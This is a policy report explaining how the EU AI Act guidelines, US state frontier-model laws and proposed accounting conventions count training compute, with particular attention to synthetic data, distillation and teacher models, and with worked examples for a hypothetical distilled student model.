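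### The two thresholds

The lower threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, but a model below the threshold can qualify if it handles an unusually wide range of tasks. The provider of a general-purpose model (normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market) has to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

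The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes the model as one with systemic risk. The provider then also has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts.

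A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that the model lacks such capabilities, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, in the preamble that explains the Act's articles, includes in this total the computation for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". At least some of the compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts. The recital doesn't specify how to treat discarded text, public datasets or the training of teacher models, but the Commission addressed these in the annex to its guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act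 authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The annex, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 118 defines what providers count toward each threshold. For the lower threshold, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", which is roughly what earlier sections called update compute. For the higher threshold, they count cumulative compute, which under paragraph 119 means all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Paragraphs 120 to 122 apply this rule to particular activities.

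| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training earlier models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
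| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

Discarded samples count because the developer needed them to find the good ones. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 goes into the total.

Paragraph 123 lets providers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, as long as they document their assumptions. Paragraph 124 allows both the chip formula and the token formula. Under paragraph 125, all operations count equally, whether they use 8-bit or 32-bit numbers.

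A margin of 30% is wide enough that some of the uncertainties described earlier do not matter. Estimates of the operations in R1's reinforcement learning differ by a factor of up to twenty, but even the highest is about 5% of R1's total when V3-Base is included.

The margin is much too narrow for a developer that doesn't know the size of its generator. For Phi-4, guesses at GPT-4o's size and the share of text that Microsoft kept give cumulative totals from 8.6 × 10^23 to 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had foreseen this problem. Its April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have let providers use "reasonable estimates" for data that they bought or generated with another company's model. The final text has no special provision for such data.

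### The worked student under each rule

The table applies each rule to the 8-billion-parameter student and its 405-billion-parameter teacher.

| Rule | Every token kept | One token in ten kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold (10^23) | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Higher threshold (10^25), private dataset | 8.6 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Higher threshold (10^25), public dataset | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
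| If teacher training also counted | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

If only the compute for its updates is counted, the student is at about half the lower threshold, so the Commission would not normally treat it as a general-purpose model. But the Commission's list of reference models includes one with only 600 million parameters that is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The student would cross the threshold after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens.

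The AI Office's draft threshold was 10^22 FLOP, which would have covered the student model. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the original reference models were unrepresentative, because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

With generation compute included, the student stays below 10^25 FLOP in both columns. It would cross the threshold if the developer kept fewer than about one token in twelve. Such a rate is plausible, since the earlier example of ten answers and a vote kept only one token in twenty, and at that rate generation takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

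Oddly, the student would be above the higher threshold but below the lower one. The presumption of high-impact capabilities applies only to general-purpose models, and the student's update compute would normally be too low for it to count as one. The Commission could still classify the student as general-purpose under the exception for unusually versatile models.

Training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would by itself put the student over the higher threshold if it counted. The Commission excludes this compute even if the same company trained both models.

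The choice between these rules would not change the classification of most of the real models in this report. Phi-4 stays below 10^25 FLOP even on the highest guess. Trinity Large would reach about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP if its generator had 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 12B reaches 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP when its assumed teacher's training is included.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is closer to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its pretraining is estimated at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 3 × 10^23 would bring it there. The compute for reinforcement learning on its specialist models probably doesn't count toward the total, because DeepSeek used those models as parents in distillation. The final model's own post-training counts, as does any attention compute the token formula leaves out.

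### Publishing the dataset

The AI Office's draft did not exempt public synthetic data. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists the exemption among the clarifications in the final version. The Commission exempted this data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for a company that collects web pages, as DeepSeek did when it picked up answers from OpenAI's models.

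The reason for the exemption doesn't apply to a developer that generated the data itself and knows what it did, but the exemption doesn't exclude that developer. Suppose the developer keeps one in twenty of the tokens it generates and publishes the resulting trillion tokens. If the exemption covers all the generation compute, the student's cumulative total falls by a factor of more than 300, from 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to 4.8 × 10^22, although the student is unchanged.

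The Commission doesn't specify whether the exemption also covers the discarded samples. A developer would normally publish only the text it kept. If generating the discarded 95% still counted, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and publication would not bring the student below the threshold. The Commission also doesn't specify whether the dataset has to be public before training begins.

The incentive to publish could have benefits, since other developers could train on the data without generating it again, as many can with FinePhrase, and outsiders could at least count the tokens. But the exemption weakens the link between the compute count and the model's capabilities, because a student model learns the same things whether or not the dataset is public.

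Failed experiments are another borderline case. If a developer generates ten trillion tokens and selects one trillion, all ten trillion count. If it generates nine trillion, decides that the method failed, and then generates one trillion with a better prompt, the first nine trillion don't count. The compute is the same in both cases, and the developer's records may be the only evidence of which happened.

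### Teacher probabilities, rollouts and reward scores

The Commission's rule on synthetic data covers the forward passes "used to generate the data". A teacher that reads existing text and supplies probabilities for each next token writes no text, so whether this rule applies is debatable. But the exemption for parent models covers only their training, and the general rule covers everything that contributes to capabilities. The teacher's forward passes therefore probably count towards the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For 1 trillion tokens, they take 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as generating the text would.

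The answer matters more at the lower threshold. One could argue that the teacher's passes contribute directly to parameter updates, because every update uses their results. The student's total would then be 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than eight times the threshold, and the Commission would normally treat the student as a general-purpose model. One could equally argue that only the student's own forward and backward passes contribute directly, in which case its total would be half the threshold.

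The compute used to generate rollouts counts towards the higher threshold, since rollouts are normally private synthetic data, but it may not count towards the lower one. Excluding it would rarely change whether a model with a long pretraining run reaches the lower threshold.

Reward models can make a larger difference. In Gemma 2's reinforcement learning, the reward model's scoring took about 70% of the operations. The Commission exempts the training of reward models, but the general rule seems to include running them.

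### Distilling one's own model

If Meta, which trained the teacher, also makes the student, paragraph 23 of the guidelines is relevant. The Commission notes there that distillation, quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) and merging make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. It treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run, and anything the provider later develops from that run as part of the same model.

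The guidelines could be read to make Meta's student a later development of the 405-billion-parameter model, and so part of a model with systemic risk. They could also be read to make it a new model, because training it on a trillion tokens was a large pretraining run of its own. The second reading seems better for a student that starts from random weights and learns general abilities from its training text. Gemma 2's 9-billion-parameter model is a similar case. R1, by contrast, started from V3-Base's weights, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would be one model under paragraph 23.

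In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper interprets the guidelines to mean that a developer who distils or quantises a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take the original model's compute into account. The smaller version would then be a general-purpose model whenever the original was.

This works for quantisation, because the compressed model consists of the original's weights. For distillation, it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 122, where the Commission excludes the training of parent models "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". That phrase suggests the Commission foresaw that a teacher and its student might be the same model under paragraph 23 and chose to exclude the teacher's training even then.

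The duties that apply to a teacher model could still extend to its student, even if the teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total. If Meta's student is part of the 405-billion-parameter model's lifecycle, Meta has to cover it in that model's risk assessment. Another company that trained an identical student on the same text would not have this duty.

A student model's total depends more on its starting point than on the name of the technique. Under paragraph 121, a model's cumulative total includes the compute behind any weights it starts from. This would seem to apply if the developer made the student by cutting down the 405-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left. If two 8-billion-parameter students learned from the same teacher, the one that started from random weights could have a total of 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the one that started from pieces of the teacher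 could have a total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Modifying another company's model

Under paragraph 63, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties are then limited to documenting the modification and the new data. This limit does not apply if the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model then has it too.

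DeepSeek was far below the one-third limit when it fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's samples. The fine-tuning took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.07% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen. Cursor had more reason to check its compute against the limit when it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If K2.5 took as much compute as K2, the limit would be about 10^24 FLOP, enough to update the model on roughly 5 trillion tokens of rollouts.

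A company that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute the original took. If it can't estimate the figure either, paragraph 64 replaces that figure with the relevant threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

The replacement limit can be much stricter. A third of Qwen3-8B's compute is about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train it on 12 trillion more tokens. If nobody outside Alibaba knew the model's token count, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 700 billion tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would fall from 5.2 trillion tokens to 1.4 trillion. A developer that hides a model's token count may therefore make the model riskier for others to build on.

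The Commission sets the limit relative to the original model's compute because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. It expects few current modifications to reach that limit. DLA Piper reports that it has seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets materially change a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B supports that observation. The one-third rule is a fair test of how much work a company did on a model but a poor guide to whether the model changed a little or a lot.

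### The Joint Research Centre's expert study

The Commission had expert advice to count less. Erben and colleagues, whose study for its Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position, proposed a framework based partly on a measurement brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They suggest asking two questions about any computation:

- Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
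- Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. AlphaGo Zero's self-play counts, for example, because its value came from matching the program's current level of play. Text that would be just as useful for training another model doesn't count, whether it is public or private.

Under this framework, the total for the student in the worked example is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP however many tokens the developer discards. If the student instead learns from the teacher's probabilities, the total rises to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, because the study lists such distillation among the computations that count. The teacher uses the same amount of compute in both cases.

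The distinction doesn't clearly follow from the second question. A teacher's probabilities for a fixed document depend on the teacher and the document, not on the student, so a developer can store them and reuse them for other students. The probabilities clearly depend on the student's current state only in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text. The study acknowledges that distillation needs more specialised consideration.

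To limit paperwork, a further rule would exempt providers from tracking operations in detail if those operations together made up less than 20% of the total. The study derives this figure from the average gap between chip-based and token-based estimates. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the error to about 18%, which the study rounds up to 20%. Providers would have to report both estimates, whereas the Commission accepts either one.

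The 20% rule would work well for most post-training, but not for a model close to a threshold. If a provider tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP and left out another 15% of the total, the full figure would be 1.06 × 10^25, and a company's legal duties change at exactly 10^25. The study argues that errors of this size matter little because thresholds operate on a scale of factors of ten, which is true of capabilities but not of legal duties.

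### Preference tuning in Tülu 3 405B

Erben and colleagues test the framework on Tülu 3 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 405B. In its preference tuning, the institute:

1. had a pool of other models, and Tülu itself, answer a set of prompts
2. had a capable model such as GPT-4o grade the answers
3. sorted the answers into pairs of better and worse ones
4. used a frozen copy of Tülu to calculate the probability of each answer
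5. trained Tülu to favour the better answers, using the frozen copy's probabilities as a reference point.

The study leaves out the first three steps because other developers could reuse the answers and grades. It counts the training itself and the frozen copy's passes, which produce probabilities useful only for training this model. At 8 operations per parameter per token, over about 150 million tokens, these two steps took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/80,000 of Llama's training compute. The 20% rule would excuse the institute from tracking them, although a regulator could still ask for the figure.

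This stage raised Tülu's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. According to the study, the overall gain is marginal, but such techniques can greatly improve particular capabilities, including some relevant to systemic risk.

The example also shows that the second question is hard to apply. Some of the answers in the first step came from Tülu itself, so they depended on the model's state during training. The study still groups them with the reusable data, because someone else could train on them too. Under the Commission's rules, all the answers would count towards the cumulative total unless the institute published them.

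### Reasons for leaving out reusable synthetic data

The study gives several reasons for excluding synthetic text. Developers can store it and train many models on it, so generating it is more like assembling a dataset than training a model. Nobody counts the effort behind human-written text. An auditor may also be unable to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a public set of graded answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed. The share of samples that developers discard varies so much that there is no standard amount of compute per sample. Finally, a company that generates its own data should not face a higher count than one that buys the same data.

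These are good reasons not to count data of unknown origin, but they are weaker for a developer's own private data. DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU-hours for creating R1's fine-tuning data, so a company can evidently keep such records. A varying discard rate makes it hard to estimate the compute from the finished dataset, but the developer can still add up the compute the generator used. The possibility of reuse could justify dividing the compute among several models rather than leaving it out of every total. Under the study's rule, the compute used to generate 8 trillion private tokens for Trinity Large would not count towards any model.

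Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 supports the opposite view, since it names synthetic data generation. The Commission could hardly have excluded all synthetic data generation without contradicting the recital, and it adopted the argument about indistinguishable data only for public datasets.

### Microsoft's request

At least one large developer also asked the authorities to drop synthetic data from the count. The request appears in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's public lobbying register. According to the Lobbyregister entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025, less than four weeks before the Commission published the guidelines.

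Microsoft argued that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture. A whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the mixture, and Microsoft considered it technically infeasible to isolate the compute used to generate the part that does.

The Commission, by contrast, also counts the compute used to generate unused samples, so the developer can total the generator's compute without separating out the samples it kept. This is still difficult when another company ran the generator, as it was when Microsoft trained Phi-4 on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

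Microsoft also wanted the higher threshold raised to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, but the July guidelines still use 10^25. It opposed a rule in the AI Office's draft that added the compute of a modification to that of the original model. Under that rule, a small company that fine-tuned a model just below 10^25 FLOP could have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. Microsoft warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold. The final guidelines omit this rule, though not necessarily because Microsoft objected.

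### Enforcement and public summaries

The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its *General FAQ*, providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. V3, R1 and Phi-4 are all old enough for the later deadline to apply.

The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as training methods change. In May 2026 its publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still had only the original version.

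Most of what providers report about compute stays confidential. They give the AI Office their estimate and method when they notify it of a model above 10^25 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, they keep the figures in technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty, so it may have no routine record of how much compute went into them.

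The main public document is the summary of training content. The Commission has published a template for it, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). Open-source models need a summary too. The Act requires the summary to describe the training content in sufficient detail, which is different from accounting for the compute that produced that content. A list of datasets would not show how large the generator model was or how many samples the developer discarded.

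The duty to publish a summary applies only to general-purpose models. At 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, the student model in the worked example would normally fall outside that duty, so its developer could sell it in Europe without telling the public that another model had written all of its training text.

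## What American laws count

California, New York and Illinois regulate AI models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European Union's higher threshold. Each law has one sentence about which compute to count, and none of the three sentences mentions synthetic data or teacher models. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill with a separate rule for distilled models, but the governor negotiated a rewrite that left out that rule.

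### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and adaptable to many tasks.

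The total must include the compute for the first training run. It must also include whatever the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" of an earlier foundation model.

The developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The release report includes details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it doesn't have to give the training compute or name a teacher model.

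New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition and counting rule (New York State Senate, 2026). So does Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026. The wording appears in the engrossed version (the text as one chamber passed it) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the enacted definition in much the same way.

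The laws differ slightly on who counts as a frontier developer. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The counting rule includes the original run, so the result is a frontier model in all three states. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests the company is not one, because somebody else did most of the training. The engrossed Illinois text lacks those words, so the company's status there is less clear.

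Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules on safety plans and reports, not how it counted its compute. A developer that calculates its own total as just below 10^26 doesn't need an auditor.

### What the counting rule leaves unsaid

"Include" usually introduces a minimum rather than a complete list, so compute that the rule doesn't name may still count.

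| Compute | In the text? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Counts |
| Training behind the weights a model starts from | Yes | Counts |
| Generating rollouts | Not named | Counts, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Running a teacher to supply probabilities | Not named | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic text | Not named | Unclear |
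| Training a separate teacher | Not named | Doesn't count |

Rollouts are the easiest of the unnamed items to justify counting, because reinforcement learning can't happen without them. A developer could still argue that only the updates train the model. Suppose pretraining takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes another 5 × 10^25, a quarter of it for generating the rollouts. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 with the rollouts and 9.8 × 10^25 without them, so the model would fall below the threshold under the developer's argument.

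Synthetic text is harder to classify. Generating it looks more like collecting data than training, as Erben and colleagues argued in Europe. California's legislators also did not copy the European Union's explicit mention of synthetic data, which was already law. But much of a model's ability can come from such text, and the Act is meant to track the most capable models.

The total probably excludes the compute used to train a teacher model if the student starts from random weights. The rule refers to modifications of a preceding model, and such a student isn't a modified version of its teacher. A student cut down from the teacher's weights would be a modified version, so its total would include all of the teacher's training compute.

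The rule names reinforcement learning, but it can still be unclear which reinforcement learning compute counts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base, then went back to V3-Base to make R1. On a literal reading of the rule, the compute for R1-Zero counts towards R1, because DeepSeek applied it to the model that R1 started from. It doesn't count if the rule covers only the training that R1's own weights went through.

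These questions will affect more developers as models grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is above the threshold, and whether a developer can tell before training starts. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text would make both harder, because outsiders can't see discarded samples and developers don't know in advance how many they will discard. But leaving that compute out also has a drawback. LawAI, a legal research group, told California's policy advisers that some models below a compute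 threshold may deserve coverage because of distillation and similar techniques.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model could qualify as a frontier model in two ways:

- Training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.
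- Its developer distilled it from a model that met both of those conditions, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The Act counted only the final training run toward compute cost, priced at average published US cloud computing rates. It defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Its duties applied only to large developers, those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models.

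Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, discussed an earlier draft in *The RAISE Act*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He called the clause largely a response to DeepSeek, meant to reach developers, especially overseas, that use a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities and risks. He said it wouldn't have covered DeepSeek's V3, which he described as a student of OpenAI's o1, because o1's training compute was below 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's own report names an internal R1 model as V3's teacher.

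The $5 million floor works like a second compute threshold. At V3's pretraining speed and $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the main threshold of 10^26. A developer could therefore have a frontier model while staying far below the main threshold.

But DeepSeek might not have had any duties. V3's reported cost of $5.576 million is just above the floor. Even if V3 had learned from a frontier model, DeepSeek would have needed about 18 models at that price to reach $100 million. Bores gave a similar example of 20 distillations at $5 million each. DeepSeek had surprised people because it was a newcomer with one cheap and capable model. The clause would have covered rich companies that distil often, but not a newcomer like that.

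### Why the clause disappeared

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of its text, and she signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final definition drops the clause and leaves out distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

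Hochul gave a general reason in her memorandum, objecting to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The passages that law firms quote do not discuss distillation. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a near copy of California's SB 53, and that legislators then bargained some of their own provisions back in. It lists the compute-cost test for large developers and the ban on releasing unsafe models among the provisions they lost, but not the distillation clause. The clause probably disappeared because SB 53 had nothing like it.

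The dropped cost test would have covered developers that spend heavily on training but have little revenue, including some in China. Under the $500 million revenue test, these developers avoid the heavier duties even if their models exceed 10^26 FLOP.

### Covering a student because of its origin

Under a distillation clause, a regulator has to establish whether a frontier model taught the student and how much the student's own training cost, but doesn't have to add up the teacher's compute. For Phi-4, the regulator wouldn't need to know how much text GPT-4o generated or how much of it Microsoft discarded. It also wouldn't have to divide a teacher's training compute among its students, and a developer couldn't lower the total by publishing its synthetic data, as it may be able to do in Europe.

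The regulator still needs to know whether the teacher's compute passed 10^26 FLOP. (New York's bill also required the teacher's cost.) A student's developer may not know whether a closed model passed that threshold. The release reports that the three states require could help if they clearly identified which models had.

Defining distillation is harder. New York's wording would have left out several common practices:

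- The teacher had to be larger than the student. DeepSeek's R1 learned from models of its own size.
- The technique had to be supervised learning. That might exclude reinforcement learning in which a teacher only grades answers, as DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to do.
- The student needed similar capabilities. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o in some subjects and did far worse in others, so it's unclear whether it would have qualified.
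- The teacher had to be a frontier model because of its own compute and cost. A company could distil a frontier model into a smaller one and then use that one to teach a third, which the clause would not cover.

A broader definition can cover too much. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting a model for outputs that can train a different model. That description covers student models of any size and ability. It would also cover a developer that adds a few hundred answers from a frontier model to trillions of tokens of ordinary text, unless the law set a minimum amount of such data. A minimum would require some of the counting that the clause was meant to avoid.

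The regulator also has to prove which model the student was distilled from. Outside tests can sometimes identify the teacher from a list of candidates, but the strongest evidence is in the two companies' records. New York's bill did not require developers to declare their teachers. Without that requirement, a developer that documents its training openly is easier to regulate than one that hides it.

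SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This origin test would have been easier to enforce, because an auditor with both models' weights can check whether one was fine-tuned from the other, but not whether a student that started from random weights was distilled from a teacher.

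### The worked student under each law

The table shows what each law would count for the 8-billion-parameter student and its 405-billion-parameter teacher.

| Law and reading | Student's figure | Required figure |
|---|---|---|
| Current state laws, updates only | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^26 |
| Current state laws, plus generation with every token kept | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^26 |
| Current state laws, plus generation with one token in ten kept | 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 |
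| Current state laws, plus that generation and the teacher's training | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 |
| First RAISE Act, teacher's compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 |
| First RAISE Act, cost of the student's updates | about $78,000 | $5 million |

Under the current state laws in California, New York and Illinois, the student would be below the threshold on every reading, even with the teacher's training included. It would cross the threshold only if the compute used for generation counted and the developer kept fewer than about one in 120 generated tokens, or one in 76 if the teacher's training counted too.

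The first RAISE Act would not have covered the student either, because the teacher is too small and the student cost too little to train. The cost figure assumes V3's pretraining speed and $2 per GPU-hour. Generating the trillion tokens could cost about $5 million more at the low chip utilisation measured for REWIRE, but that work comes before the "final training run" and so probably wouldn't have counted.

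The clause would have made a difference for a bigger student. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model learns from 15 trillion tokens written by a teacher that meets the bill's compute and cost conditions. The student's updates take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $10 million. If its abilities were close enough to the teacher's, the first RAISE Act would have treated it as a frontier model. Under the current laws, its updates are about a sixteenth of the threshold, and whether it qualifies depends on how much of the compute used to generate the tokens counts.

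### Federal rules and bills

The states' threshold matches an older federal one, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued an export rule that used 10^26 operations as the threshold for controlling the weights of closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

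A later executive order from the Trump administration sets up voluntary oversight of "frontier models" but does not define them by a compute figure. It leaves the definition to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) deals with distillation without counting compute. It targets "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, which are unauthorised attempts to extract a model's capabilities to train or improve another model, for example by using false credentials or breaking the terms of service. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April. It would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

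The definition sets no minimum number of answers or size for the student model. The volume of requests matters only as evidence of their purpose, along with their timing, their concentration on particular capabilities and any coordination between accounts. Most of that evidence would come from the teacher model's owner.

This bill would not cover the student in the worked example because its teacher's weights are public. If the teacher were a closed American model, whether the bill applied would depend on how the developer got access and what the owner's terms allowed. Two developers could train identical students with the same compute, and the bill would treat only the one without permission as having carried out an attack. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim but criticises its reliance on terms of service and argues that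 its definition is broad enough to discourage legitimate research.

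## Proposed accounting rules and the sharing of a teacher's compute

European and American laws either leave out the training of a separate teacher or don't mention it. An industry group, a team of three researchers and the research group Epoch AI have each proposed a way to count training compute. Their purposes differ, and their totals for the student in the worked example can differ by a factor of 800.

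### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum's members are large AI developers, which may have to report their own models under a compute threshold. In its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Forum accepts compute as a temporary stand-in for capability and tries to count only the operations that make a model more capable.

The Forum leaves out repeated calculations because they don't improve the model. To save memory, for example, developers often throw away intermediate results in the forward pass and calculate them again in the backward pass. The Forum also leaves out discarded versions of a model because, it argues, the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Developers can ignore details that together change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, developers need to report only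 the best one every six months.

The Forum doesn't mention teachers or synthetic data. Its closest rule defines what counts as one model. If a developer joins several separately trained models and then trains the combination, the compute for all of them counts toward the total. If the models only work side by side, like a chatbot and a safety filter, each has its own total. A developer doesn't normally join a teacher and its student, so each presumably has its own total too.

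The rule on discarded versions is harder to apply to R1-Zero. It looks like a discarded branch because DeepSeek went back to V3-Base to train R1, but DeepSeek included R1-Zero's answers in R1's training data, so the Forum's reason for ignoring discarded branches doesn't hold. The Forum published the brief in May 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and doesn't seem to have updated it.

### Casper and colleagues' principles

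Casper and colleagues are more worried that developers will use gaps in the rules to report low totals. They would count all the compute a developer uses to make a model, teachers included, but exempt open resources that the developer gets from others for free. They also want itemised reports, which would let a regulator see the teacher's compute separately from the student's.

The exemption makes the student's total depend on who trains it. The table applies the conventions to the 8-billion-parameter student. It assumes that the developer keeps every token and that the Forum's convention excludes synthetic data, which it doesn't mention.

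| Who makes the student | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, which trained the teacher | 4.8 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Another company, which downloads the teacher and generates the text | 4.8 × 10^22 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Another company, which downloads the finished text | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^22 |

Casper and colleagues' figures are a fair record of what each developer did, but they are less useful as a guide to capability because the three students are identical. The exemption could also reward a company for having a partner train and release the teacher. It wouldn't apply if the teacher were a closed model that the developer paid to use, and the developer would then have to include a figure that only the teacher's owner knows.

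### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database, which it keeps mainly to study trends, had 3,545 models in June 2026. According to the documentation page *Estimation*, a model's compute total includes its own pretraining and that of any pretrained base model it uses as a component. Fine-tuning compute has a separate column, and a copy of the data on DataHub has another for post-training compute.

According to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* (2025), an essay Epoch AI wrote with staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI adds pretraining and post-training compute together and leaves out other uses, such as generating synthetic data. Epoch AI's documentation has no rule for a teacher's training or its forward passes, and its *Changelog*, which runs to July 2025, doesn't record one either.

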